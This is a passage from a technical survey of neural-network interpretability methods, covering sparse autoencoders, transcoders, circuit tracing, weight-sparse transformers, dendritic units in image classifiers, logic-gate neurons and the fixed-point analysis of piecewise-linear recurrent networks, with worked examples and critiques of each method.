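A sparse autoencoder searches a layer's activity for meaningful directions. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the layer's activity x, and train the autoencoder to rebuild x from a longer list in which only K entries may be nonzero:

x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

The encoder W_enc gives every entry on the long list a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec has one direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by its entry's score and adds the results to get x̂. Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. For the pentagon, x has two numbers and the list has five entries. With K = 1, the decoder should end up containing the five arrows.

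The method assumes that activity is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, but it assumes almost nothing about the units that produced the activity. Researchers could therefore apply it to branched units, or to the memory of a state-space model, as readily as to ReLUs. However, it describes only the numbers they give it, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs of ELM neurons would show nothing of the 15 memories inside each one.

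An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activity well without learning the features the network uses. Suppose a network represents red, blue, square and circle as four directions, and every input has one colour and one shape. An autoencoder with four entries could learn those directions and use two per input. It could also learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" and use one per input. Both sets reconstruct the activity perfectly, and the set of combinations is sparser, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

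Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the features an autoencoder finds are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and that individual features can change from one training run to the next, although the broader subspaces they occupy recur. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two more known failures, features that never activate and features that duplicate each other.

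Korznikov and colleagues could measure how accurately an autoencoder finds a layer's parts, because the parts of their sparse layers are known. Each layer's output is a sum of eight directions from a list of 8,192. They gave the autoencoder a list of the same length and set K to 8, so its assumptions held exactly. They compared each true direction with the closest one the autoencoder found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.465, and none of the variants they tried did noticeably better.

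### Transcoders

A transcoder has almost the same formula, but it predicts a layer's output y from the layer's input x:

ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

A transcoder is in effect a wide, sparse layer of simple units that replaces a narrower, tangled one. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the average similarity to the true directions rose to 0.709, and the reconstruction error was about a quarter of the autoencoder's. Their explanation is that an autoencoder can rebuild the output from any convenient set of directions, while a transcoder must also match how the output depends on the input.

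The test favoured the transcoder, because a transcoder is built much like the layer it had to recover. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the transcoder's sparsity rule, and it still recovered the directions at least 1.5 times as well as the autoencoder. But every version, like the layer itself, consisted of weighted sums followed by a cut-off. The result does not show how well a transcoder would recover the parts of a layer that multiplies signals, such as a bilinear layer. For units with memory, the present input alone does not determine the output, so researchers would have to include the internal state in x.

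### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of steps. Researchers replace a model's layers of simple units with transcoders, give the model a prompt and note which features become active. For each pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one contributed to the later one. They keep the largest contributions and draw them as a graph. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives an example in which a feature for Michael Jordan and a feature for sport combine into a feature for a discussion about basketball.

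The calculation works only if whatever lies between features is simple. The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. If one feature adds the direction a and another reads along the direction d, the connection between them is the single number d·a, called a virtual weight. Multiplying this weight by the first feature's activity gives that feature's contribution to the second. If the units between features had branches or memories, a single number could not describe the connection.

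Superposition also affects virtual weights. In a pentagon with arrows of length 1, neighbouring features have a virtual weight of 0.31 even if they are unrelated. Turner and colleagues found such interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote the model out as virtual weights between pieces of text, positions, 4,096 transcoder features and possible outputs, which took about 331 million numbers. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is instead to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, but other contributions outweigh it.

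Removing interference did not leave a readable model. Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by their effect on the model's output and deleted the weakest. Deleting 70% lowered the probability the model typically gives to the correct next piece of text by about 1%, and deleting 85% lowered it by about 7%. That still leaves about 50 million weights in a single-layer model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, badly hurt performance. Nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average, so a better ranking would probably not help much. They suspect that the model needs a better set of features.

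Tracing one prompt at a time avoids much of the interference, because most features are inactive and their virtual weights have no effect. The price is that each graph explains only one prompt. There are other gaps:

- Transcoders do not reproduce a layer exactly. Researchers can add an error term to make the totals come out right, but the term explains nothing.
- Gao and colleagues point out that the method does not fully explain why attention heads look where they do.
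- Many researchers use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can feed several later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that they can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The graph then predicts the right output from the wrong mechanism.

The replacement layers may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own units are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and built a circuit-tracing method on them. This strengthens the case for simple units, since tracing circuits through the model's own units avoids the transcoder's error. But we may not be able to name the units even in a small circuit, and ordinary units scored poorly in Korznikov and colleagues'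 naming test.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits up the weights instead of the activity. For the pentagon, the correct split is five tables, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere, because the network uses a column only when its feature is present.

### Weight-sparse transformers

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained transformers with sparse connections from the start. A unit with few connections cannot easily contribute to many unrelated features. This approach is the main alternative to richer units, because it keeps the units simple and removes most of the connections between them.

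The training procedure is standard, except that after every update it keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches the target. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. A similar step makes the activations sparse by keeping only the largest values at each point in the network.

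To measure a circuit, Gao and colleagues treated each unit, each attention channel and each point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream as a node. They treated each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge. For each of their 20 coding tasks, they trained an on/off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the model reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The sixteenfold difference between sparse and ordinary models is in the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks. When they instead deleted the circuit and kept everything else, the models failed at the tasks.

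The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

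Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unknown failure is much stronger evidence of understanding a circuit than finding that it has few edges.

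At a fixed width, sparser models, which have fewer nonzero weights, had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and on harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but sets at most 90% of their weights to zero, compared with about 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

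A worse drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Hardware is part of the reason. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on anything else, such as scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. In a later post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that the benefit is certainty, since a weight that is zero cannot interfere with anything.

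A sparse model might still help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two kinds of model. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

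### What follow-up work found in 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether single weights have describable roles outside the 20 tasks. The method deletes one weight, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The weight passes if the rule holds up on ten new samples of text. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from". In that model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed. In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and most weights in the sparse models failed.

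The most serious criticism is that the method also finds circuits for things the model does not do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding on two of three English-language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori also made up a task in which the correct word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right, while the circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

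Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. There, a circuit can succeed by reading the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it was not relying on choosing the opposite gender, but many of the extracted circuits almost always failed. In other cases, a node had one role in the extracted circuit and a different one in the full model.

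As Drori says, these results count against the extraction method, not against training with sparse weights. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activity, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. Still, a search that rewards small circuits and correct answers can produce a neat explanation of something the model does not do. The bracket circuit is more convincing because it predicted mistakes that the full model then made.

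Methods that obtain sparse weights with less computation may not bring the same benefits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image-recognition transformer, then retrained it to recover accuracy. The number of weights in the circuits for recognising particular classes fell by factors of about 3 and 9, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. The circuits' share of all nodes rose slightly, from 15.0% to between 15.6% and 15.8%.

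Gao and colleagues' sixteenfold reduction is also in the number of connections, so part of it could have the same cause. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. This suggests that training with sparse weights does more than reduce the number of connections, although the doubts about the extraction apply here too. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weight tables of a trained model as products of sparse tables. According to Zhang, this produces smaller circuits at equal fidelity without having to train a sparse model from scratch.

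## Dendritic branches in image classifiers

A weight-sparse transformer loses most of its connections during training, whereas a network of branched units can start with few connections because each branch receives only a few inputs and feeds only its own unit. Chavlis and Poirazi trained such networks to classify small images and, unlike Wu and colleagues, then examined what the units respond to. They posted a preprint in 2024, and *Nature Communications* later published the study.

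### Sixteen pixels per branch

Each unit in the preprint's networks has several branches and a soma, named after the cell body of a biological neuron. Each of the K branches is a simple unit. The soma is another, and it takes the branch outputs d₁ to d_K as its inputs:

h = f(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_K d_K + b)

Here c₁ to c_K are the weights between the branches and the soma, and h is the output of the whole unit. The curve f is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. All the somas feed an output layer with one unit per class. In the training software, this is a network with two hidden layers in which most of the weights stay at zero.

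Suppose a network has 256 somas with eight branches each, and each branch receives 16 pixels. The network has 32,768 weights from pixels to branches, 2,048 from branches to somas and 2,560 from somas to ten output units, or 37,376 in total. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a fully connected network with layers of the same sizes has about 2.1 million weights, 57 times as many.

Chavlis and Poirazi tried four ways of assigning pixels to branches:

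- Random inputs. Each branch receives 16 pixels from anywhere in the image.
- Local receptive fields. Each branch receives a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, at a random position chosen separately for every branch.
- Global receptive fields. Each soma has a random position, and its branches receive patches of 4 by 4 pixels around it.
- Full inputs. Every branch receives every pixel.

### Accuracy with fewer parameters

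Across five image datasets, the dendritic networks with restricted inputs matched the best accuracy of ordinary, fully connected networks while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best networks of each type on three of the datasets, and then on two harder tests with pictures of clothing.

| Test | Ordinary | Random | Local | Global | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
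| Clothing | 89.3 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Japanese characters | 91.6 | 91.1 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 49.1 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| Clothing with strong noise | 64.2 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| Clothing, one class at a time | 28.5 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 59.3 | not reported |

The accuracy gains are mostly small, so the main benefit is that these networks need fewer parameters. CIFAR-10 is the exception, but all these networks do badly on it compared with convolutional networks, which exceed 90% accuracy.

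For the noise test, Chavlis and Poirazi chose dendritic networks that had matched the best ordinary network on clean images. With strong noise, the best of them was only about two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network, but its loss was much lower (0.93 compared with 2.61). Loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the ordinary network was probably much too sure of its wrong answers. With mild noise, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate than any of the dendritic ones.

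The difference was much larger when each batch of training images came from a single class. Networks trained this way tend to forget earlier classes while learning the current one. The ordinary network reached only 28.5%, and its results varied widely between runs.

A dendritic network differs from an ordinary one in both its branches and its restricted inputs. To separate the effects of the two, Chavlis and Poirazi trained ordinary networks with the same restricted inputs but full connections between the hidden layers. These were more efficient than fully connected networks but less efficient than dendritic ones. They also trained sparse networks with the same restricted inputs and randomly placed connections between the hidden layers. These came closer to the dendritic networks, which still had an advantage. Much of the benefit therefore comes from sparsity and restricted inputs, and the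 tree-like wiring adds to it, though how much each contributes depends on the dataset. These comparisons rely largely on efficiency scores, which combine performance with the number of parameters and the length of training, rather than on accuracy alone.

### Units that respond to several classes

Most importantly for interpretability, units in both hidden layers of the dendritic networks mostly responded to several kinds of clothing, while those in the ordinary network were mostly class-specific. Chavlis and Poirazi found this with both the entropy score and a simpler measure, the number of classes for which a unit is active on more than 400 of the 1,000 test images. The difference was larger with local and global receptive fields than with random inputs.

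Both measures count a unit as active whenever its output is above zero, however weak the response. Many other studies instead use an index based on average activity:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

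The count and the index can give opposite results. Suppose a unit is active on 60% of the images in every class, but its average activity is 10 for sandals and 0.1 for everything else. It counts as responding to all ten classes, yet its SI is 0.98. Another unit responds to 45% of sandal images and 35% of the images in every other class, always with a strength of 1. Only sandals pass the cut-off of 400 images, so the unit counts as class-specific, but its SI is 0.125. The reported contrast might therefore look different with an index that accounts for response strength.

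It is also unclear whether the branches caused the mixed selectivity. Chavlis and Poirazi compared three dendritic networks' selectivity only with the fully connected network's, and all three had restricted inputs. They did not include the control networks that they had used in the accuracy tests to separate the effect of branches from that of restricted inputs.

In the first hidden layer, the restricted inputs are the more likely cause. A branch is a simple unit, and a patch of 4 by 4 pixels covers 2% of the image. A patch of a pullover can look just like a patch of a coat, so a unit with only that input cannot distinguish them. An ordinary unit with the same 16 inputs couldn't either.

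The second layer is harder to judge because a soma with eight branches receives at most 128 pixels, or 16% of the image, and also combines them differently from an ordinary unit. Branches can produce mixed selectivity in principle. *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* reports that strongly nonlinear branches with random wiring can make a model neuron selective for combinations of three or four inputs. To find out whether branches have this effect in image classifiers, someone would have to measure selectivity in dendritic networks with full inputs and in ordinary networks with local inputs.

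### Separability and trustworthiness

Chavlis and Poirazi also asked how well whole layers separate the classes. They took each layer's activity for 2,000 test images and used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, to draw it as a flat map with one point per image. They then calculated three scores:

- The silhouette score compares a point's average distance a from its own class with its average distance b from the nearest other class, using (b − a)/max(a, b). If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the classes overlap.
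- The neighbourhood score is the share of a point's 11 nearest neighbours that belong to the same class.
- Trustworthiness measures whether points that are neighbours on the map were also neighbours before t-SNE flattened the data. A score of 1 means that the map shows no false neighbours.

In all the networks, the second hidden layer separated the classes better than the first. In the first layer, the ordinary network separated them better than the dendritic networks did, as expected from its class-specific units. The dendritic networks had higher trustworthiness, which Chavlis and Poirazi attribute to those networks' different strategy.

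Trustworthiness here describes the map, not the network's decisions. A high score is useful because it means an analyst can rely more on the flat map of the layer, but it doesn't show what any unit computes or why the network assigned an image to one class over another.

### Does class selectivity matter?

Losing class-specific units would be a serious problem for interpretability if a network's performance depended mostly on them. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested this by setting one unit's activity to zero at a time and measuring how much performance fell. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity index (SI) and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less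 damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers.

Removing one unit at a time can be misleading, because other units may carry the same information. An average over all classes can also hide damage to a few. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy for particular classes. In one layer, more than half the units caused a drop of over 10% for at least one class. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since the test sets had only 50 or 200 images per class and the analysis used the worst-affected class for each unit. Removing groups of units gave clearer results, with accuracy for a class falling by more than 40% without its ten most important units.

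Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem of redundancy by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the network's average SI. In a network trained on small photographs from 200 classes, reducing the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy close to the original 51.6%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% in the most extreme case.

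The penalty could have just shifted class-selective signals from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved.

In a later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained a larger network on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training harmed the final network, but starting the same penalty after one epoch made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many of the class-selective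 units in a trained network are left over from a stage when they were useful.

In the last group of layers, however, removing the most selective units did more damage throughout training than removing random ones. The dendritic networks were accurate with mostly mixed-selective somas, even though these somas feed directly into the output layer, where one might expect class-specific units to be most useful.

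Class-specific units can matter elsewhere, too. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), researchers switched off 26 units in an audio model that were specific to classical music and jazz. This affected the model's classification of musical genres, while switching off random units had no effect. (Units shared by two genres are mixed-selective in the strict sense.)

Selectivity may also affect robustness. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes follow-up experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which less selective networks were more robust to natural changes to images. More selective networks were more robust to some adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause mistakes. The first result fits the dendritic networks' slight advantage on very noisy images, but that advantage could have other causes, including the networks' smaller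 number of parameters.

### Harder to understand, or harder to label?

On this evidence, class selectivity is a poor guide to which units matter, at least outside the last layers. A network whose units respond to several classes is harder to label by class, but that alone does not make it harder to understand.

In some ways, a dendritic network with local inputs should be easier to study. An analyst can draw a branch's 16 weights as a picture of 4 by 4 pixels and might see that the branch detects a horizontal edge near the bottom of the image. Such a branch would be mixed-selective but easy to name, like a detector of long sleeves. A soma with eight branches has 128 pixel weights and eight branch weights, which also fit in one picture. In the fully connected network of the same size, a unit in the second layer has 2,048 inputs, and each depends on all 784 pixels.

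Mixed selectivity does make a network harder to understand in some ways. If each of 256 somas responded to every image of only one of the ten classes, about 26 would be active for a typical image, compared with about 154 if each responded to six classes. Explaining a decision would then involve six times as many active units, none of which would identify the class on its own. Some somas may also be polysemantic. A soma that adds up eight patches from different parts of the image could respond to a sleeve in one picture and a shoe strap in another. Global receptive fields keep a soma's patches close together, which might make its role easier to name.

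Chavlis and Poirazi show that the two kinds of network distribute information about classes differently. They did not try to name the units or report what happens when units are removed, so their results do not show which kind is easier to reverse-engineer.

### Branches that turn into logic gates

A different kind of branched unit can, after training, be written out as a logical rule. Ji, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *An Approximate Logic Neuron Model with a Dendritic Structure*, introduced a unit that removes its own unnecessary inputs and branches and converts what remains into AND, OR and NOT gates. In the version that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *A Dendritic Neuron Model with Adaptive Synapses Trained by Differential Evolution Algorithm*, describe, each input xᵢ first passes through its own S-shaped curve on each branch m:

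Yᵢₘ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(wᵢₘxᵢ − qᵢₘ)))

Training sets w, q and k, and k controls how steep the curve is. All inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the curve is steep, every connection ends up in one of four states:

| State | Condition | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 < q < w | w = 1, q = 0.5 | near 1 if x is above 0.5, otherwise near 0 |
| Inverse | w < q < 0 | w = −1, q = −0.5 | near 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise near 0 |
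| Constant 1 | q < 0 < w or q < w < 0 | w = 1, q = −0.5 | always near 1 |
| Constant 0 | w < 0 < q or 0 < w < q | w = −1, q = 0.5 | always near 0 |

Each branch multiplies its Y values together, which works like AND because the product is near 1 only if every factor is. The unit then adds the branches' outputs, which works roughly like OR. A final S-shaped curve turns totals above 0.5 into "yes" and totals below 0.5 into "no".

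An analyst can prune any connection in the constant-1 state, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. If any connection is in the constant-0 state, the branch's output is always 0, so the analyst can prune the whole branch.

Suppose a unit decides whether to approve a loan from the applicant's income, debt and savings, and training produces three branches:

- On branch A, income is direct with a threshold of 0.5, debt is inverse with a threshold of 0.5, and savings are constant 1.
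- On branch B, income and debt are constant 1, and savings are direct with a threshold of 0.7.
- On branch C, income is constant 0.

Branch C disappears, as do the constant-1 connections on the other two branches. The remaining rule is easy to read: approve if income is above 0.5 and debt is below 0.5, or if savings are above 0.7.

With k = 10 and the values of w and q in the table (and q = 0.7 for savings on branch B), an applicant with an income of 0.8, debt of 0.2 and savings of 0.3 gets about 0.91 from branch A and 0.02 from branch B. The total is well above 0.5, so the unit approves the loan, as does the rule. The rule also approves an applicant with an income of 0.55, debt of 0.45 and the same savings. But the two important factors on branch A are then 0.62 each, and their product is 0.39. The total is about 0.41, so the unit rejects the loan.

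*Accuracy Versus Simplification in an Approximate Logic Neural Model* (Ji, Tang and colleagues, 2020) states that the logic circuit can replace the simplified unit without losing essential information. The example of the second applicant shows that this holds only if the curves are steep or few cases fall near the thresholds. The final rule's accuracy is therefore best measured separately from the unit's.

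The demonstrations used small datasets. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *A Pruning Neural Network Model in Credit Classification Analysis*, used two sets of 690 credit applications, with 14 and 15 attributes. Wang and colleagues used five datasets with between 150 and 699 cases and at most 14 attributes, including measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. All of these tasks have two classes, because a single unit of this kind can only distinguish two. The iris dataset has three species, so Wang and colleagues asked only whether a flower belonged to one of them.

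The multiplication may make larger problems difficult. If w and q start at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, three in eight connections begin in the constant-0 state. A branch with four inputs has a 15% chance of starting with no constant-0 connections. With 14 inputs, the chance is about 1 in 700, and with the 784 pixels of a clothing image it is practically zero. Training can move connections out of this state, but the signal that adjusts each connection is multiplied by the outputs of all the other connections on its branch, so it can become very weak.

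*An Extension Network of Dendritic Neurons* also combines several of these units, but in one example pruning removed all but one of them, so the example does not show whether a network of many logic units would stay readable. Decision trees can already provide readable rules on datasets this small, and a fair test would compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

Understanding a rule also requires knowing what its inputs mean. In the Australian credit data, which Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used, the publishers replaced the attribute names and values with meaningless symbols to protect the applicants. An analyst can follow the logic of a rule learned from these data but cannot judge whether it is a sensible way to grant credit.

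## Small recurrent networks with richer units

Branches have a better-established benefit in recurrent networks, where researchers can prove that they leave exact analysis possible. Scientists often train a recurrent network on measurements of something that changes over time, such as a heartbeat, and then study the network in place of the original. This helps only if the network is easier to analyse than the thing it imitates. Daniel Durstewitz's group in Mannheim therefore uses piecewise-linear networks, which follow straight-line rules that change only where a ReLU switches on or off:

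zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁) + h

Here z is a list of M state variables, one for each unit. A determines how much of its previous state each unit keeps, W holds the weights between units, and h is a list of constants. In the dendritic version that Brenner and colleagues introduced in 2022, B shifted ReLUs take the place of one:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W Σ α_b max(0, zₜ₋₁ − θ_b) + h, summed from b = 1 to B

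Each unit has its own thresholds θ, while all units share the slopes α. Units in the conventional network already have an internal state, so the two versions differ only in how many bends each unit's response has.

### A unit that stores one bit

A single dendritic unit can do something that a single conventional unit cannot. Suppose a unit keeps half of its previous state and has two branches, with slopes of 1.5 and −1.5 and thresholds of 1 and 3. (Brenner and colleagues' units send their branch signals only to other units. This one sends them to itself, to keep the arithmetic short.)

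zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + 1.5 max(0, zₜ₋₁ − 1) − 1.5 max(0, zₜ₋₁ − 3)

The thresholds divide the possible states into three regions, with a straight-line rule in each. As in the earlier ReLU example, an analyst sets the next state equal to z in each region and checks whether the solution lies in that region.

| Region | Next state | Solution | In the region? | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
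| A: z below 1 | 0.5z | 0 | yes | it halves at each step (stable) |
| B: z from 1 to 3 | 2z − 1.5 | 1.5 | yes | it doubles at each step (unstable) |
| C: z above 3 | 0.5z + 3 | 6 | yes | it halves at each step (stable) |

The unit settles at 0 if it starts below 1.5 and at 6 if it starts above, so it can store one bit. Two stable fixed points on a line need an unstable one between them, for a total of three. A conventional unit normally has at most two, because it has only two regions and each normally holds at most one fixed point.

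The check in the fourth column matters when the parameters change. If the second threshold falls from 3 to 1.2, region B covers only 1 to 1.2, so its solution of 1.5 lies outside the region. In region C, the rule becomes 0.5z + 0.3, whose solution of 0.6 is also outside its region. Only the fixed point at 0 remains, and the unit can no longer store anything. The same algebra shows that the memory disappears when the threshold reaches exactly 1.5, a value that an analyst who could only run simulations would have to search for.

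For a conventional network of M units, a region is a choice of which ReLUs are on. If D is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for every ReLU that is on and zeros elsewhere, the only candidate for a fixed point in that region is

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h

where I is the identity table, with ones on the diagonal. The candidate counts if its positive entries are the ones that D assumes. It is stable if all the eigenvalues of A + WD, which give the factors by which deviations grow or shrink, are smaller than 1 in size. The dendritic formula is similar, with sums of slopes in place of the ones and a correction for the thresholds. The method also finds cycles, in which the network returns to the same state after k steps, by applying the rules for k regions in a row and solving for a state that comes back to itself.

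Brenner and colleagues timed this on a piecewise-linear network trained to imitate the Lorenz system, three equations that model air circulation and produce chaos. They found all the fixed points in under a second, and they found cycles of up to 40 steps within 20 seconds.

### Fewer state variables for the same job

Brenner and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite M dendritic units with B branches each as a conventional piecewise-linear network of M × B units, the exact conversion that the bump units illustrated. The proof makes B copies of every state and subtracts a different threshold from each, so that all the bends move to zero. For the bit-storing unit, the copies are u = z − 1 and v = z − 3:

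uₜ = 0.5 uₜ₋₁ + 1.5 max(0, uₜ₋₁) − 1.5 max(0, vₜ₋₁) − 0.5

vₜ = 0.5 vₜ₋₁ + 1.5 max(0, uₜ₋₁) − 1.5 max(0, vₜ₋₁) − 1.5

The fixed point at z = 6 becomes u = 5 and v = 3, which satisfies both equations. Because of this theorem, every established result about conventional piecewise-linear networks also applies to dendritic ones.

The theorem suggests that a dendritic network should need fewer state variables, and Brenner and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate several systems. The table shows four of them: the Lorenz system, a nerve cell that fires in bursts, a ten-variable weather model and a simulated population of neurons. Each entry gives the network's number of state variables and then, in brackets, a measure of how much its long-run behaviour differs in shape from the true system's (lower is better). The LSTM hybrid is built on a standard recurrent network with gated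 memory. A neural differential equation uses an ordinary feedforward network to calculate how fast each state variable changes.

| System | Dendritic | Conventional piecewise-linear | LSTM hybrid | Neural differential equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 22 (0.13) | 30 (0.40) | 29 (0.85) | 3 (0.15) |
| Bursting neuron | 26 (0.61) | 43 (0.63) | 45 (2.83) | 3 (3.85) |
| Weather model | 50 (0.04) | 64 (0.05) | 62 (0.23) | 10 (0.21) |
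| Neural population | 75 (0.37) | 98 (0.60) | 56 (0.29) | 50 (9.56) |

The networks in each row have roughly equal numbers of parameters, from about 1,000 for the Lorenz system to about 10,000 for the neural population, where the conventional network has 12,102. Networks with branches needed 22% to 40% fewer state variables than conventional piecewise-linear networks, with no loss of accuracy. Reservoir computers, which train only the output weights of a large fixed network, needed 200 to 711 state variables.

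The dendritic networks did not always have the fewest variables. The LSTM hybrid imitated the neural population slightly better with 56 variables, and the neural differential equation came close on the Lorenz system with only three. A method called SINDy did better still on the Lorenz system, with three variables and 252 parameters. It assembles equations from a library of ready-made terms, which included those of the true Lorenz equations. SINDy failed on the neural population and on recordings of brain and heart activity, where nobody could supply the right terms in advance.

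A network with richer units can use fewer of them, but each unit has more parameters. The dendritic network for the Lorenz system has 22 units with 20 branches each, so it has 440 thresholds and 20 slopes, which together make up nearly half of its 1,032 parameters.

### More branches, more regions

Those thresholds also increase the number of regions an analyst may have to check. B thresholds divide one unit's states into B + 1 intervals, so M units have (B + 1)^M regions. Two units with two branches each have nine regions. The 22-unit dendritic network for the Lorenz system, with 20 thresholds per unit, has 21²² regions, or about 10²⁹. The conventional 30-unit network has 2³⁰, or about a billion. At a million regions per second, checking them all would take about 18 minutes for the conventional network and about four quadrillion years for the dendritic one.

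The dendritic network therefore has fewer state variables but far more regions. Cycles make the problem worse because a cycle of k steps can pass through any sequence of k regions.

In practice, researchers don't check every region. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search method called SCYFI, which starts in a random region and solves the equation there. If the solution lies outside that region, the search moves to the region that contains it and tries again. For example, when the bit-storing unit's second threshold has fallen to 1.2, a search that starts in region C gets 0.6, which lies in region A. Solving the equation for region A then gives the true fixed point at 0.

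According to later work by the same group, the search time often grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. Every fixed point the search returns is exact, but it stops after a set number of random starts, so it may miss some. This is a real weakness for a safety argument that depends on the absence of some unwanted stable state.

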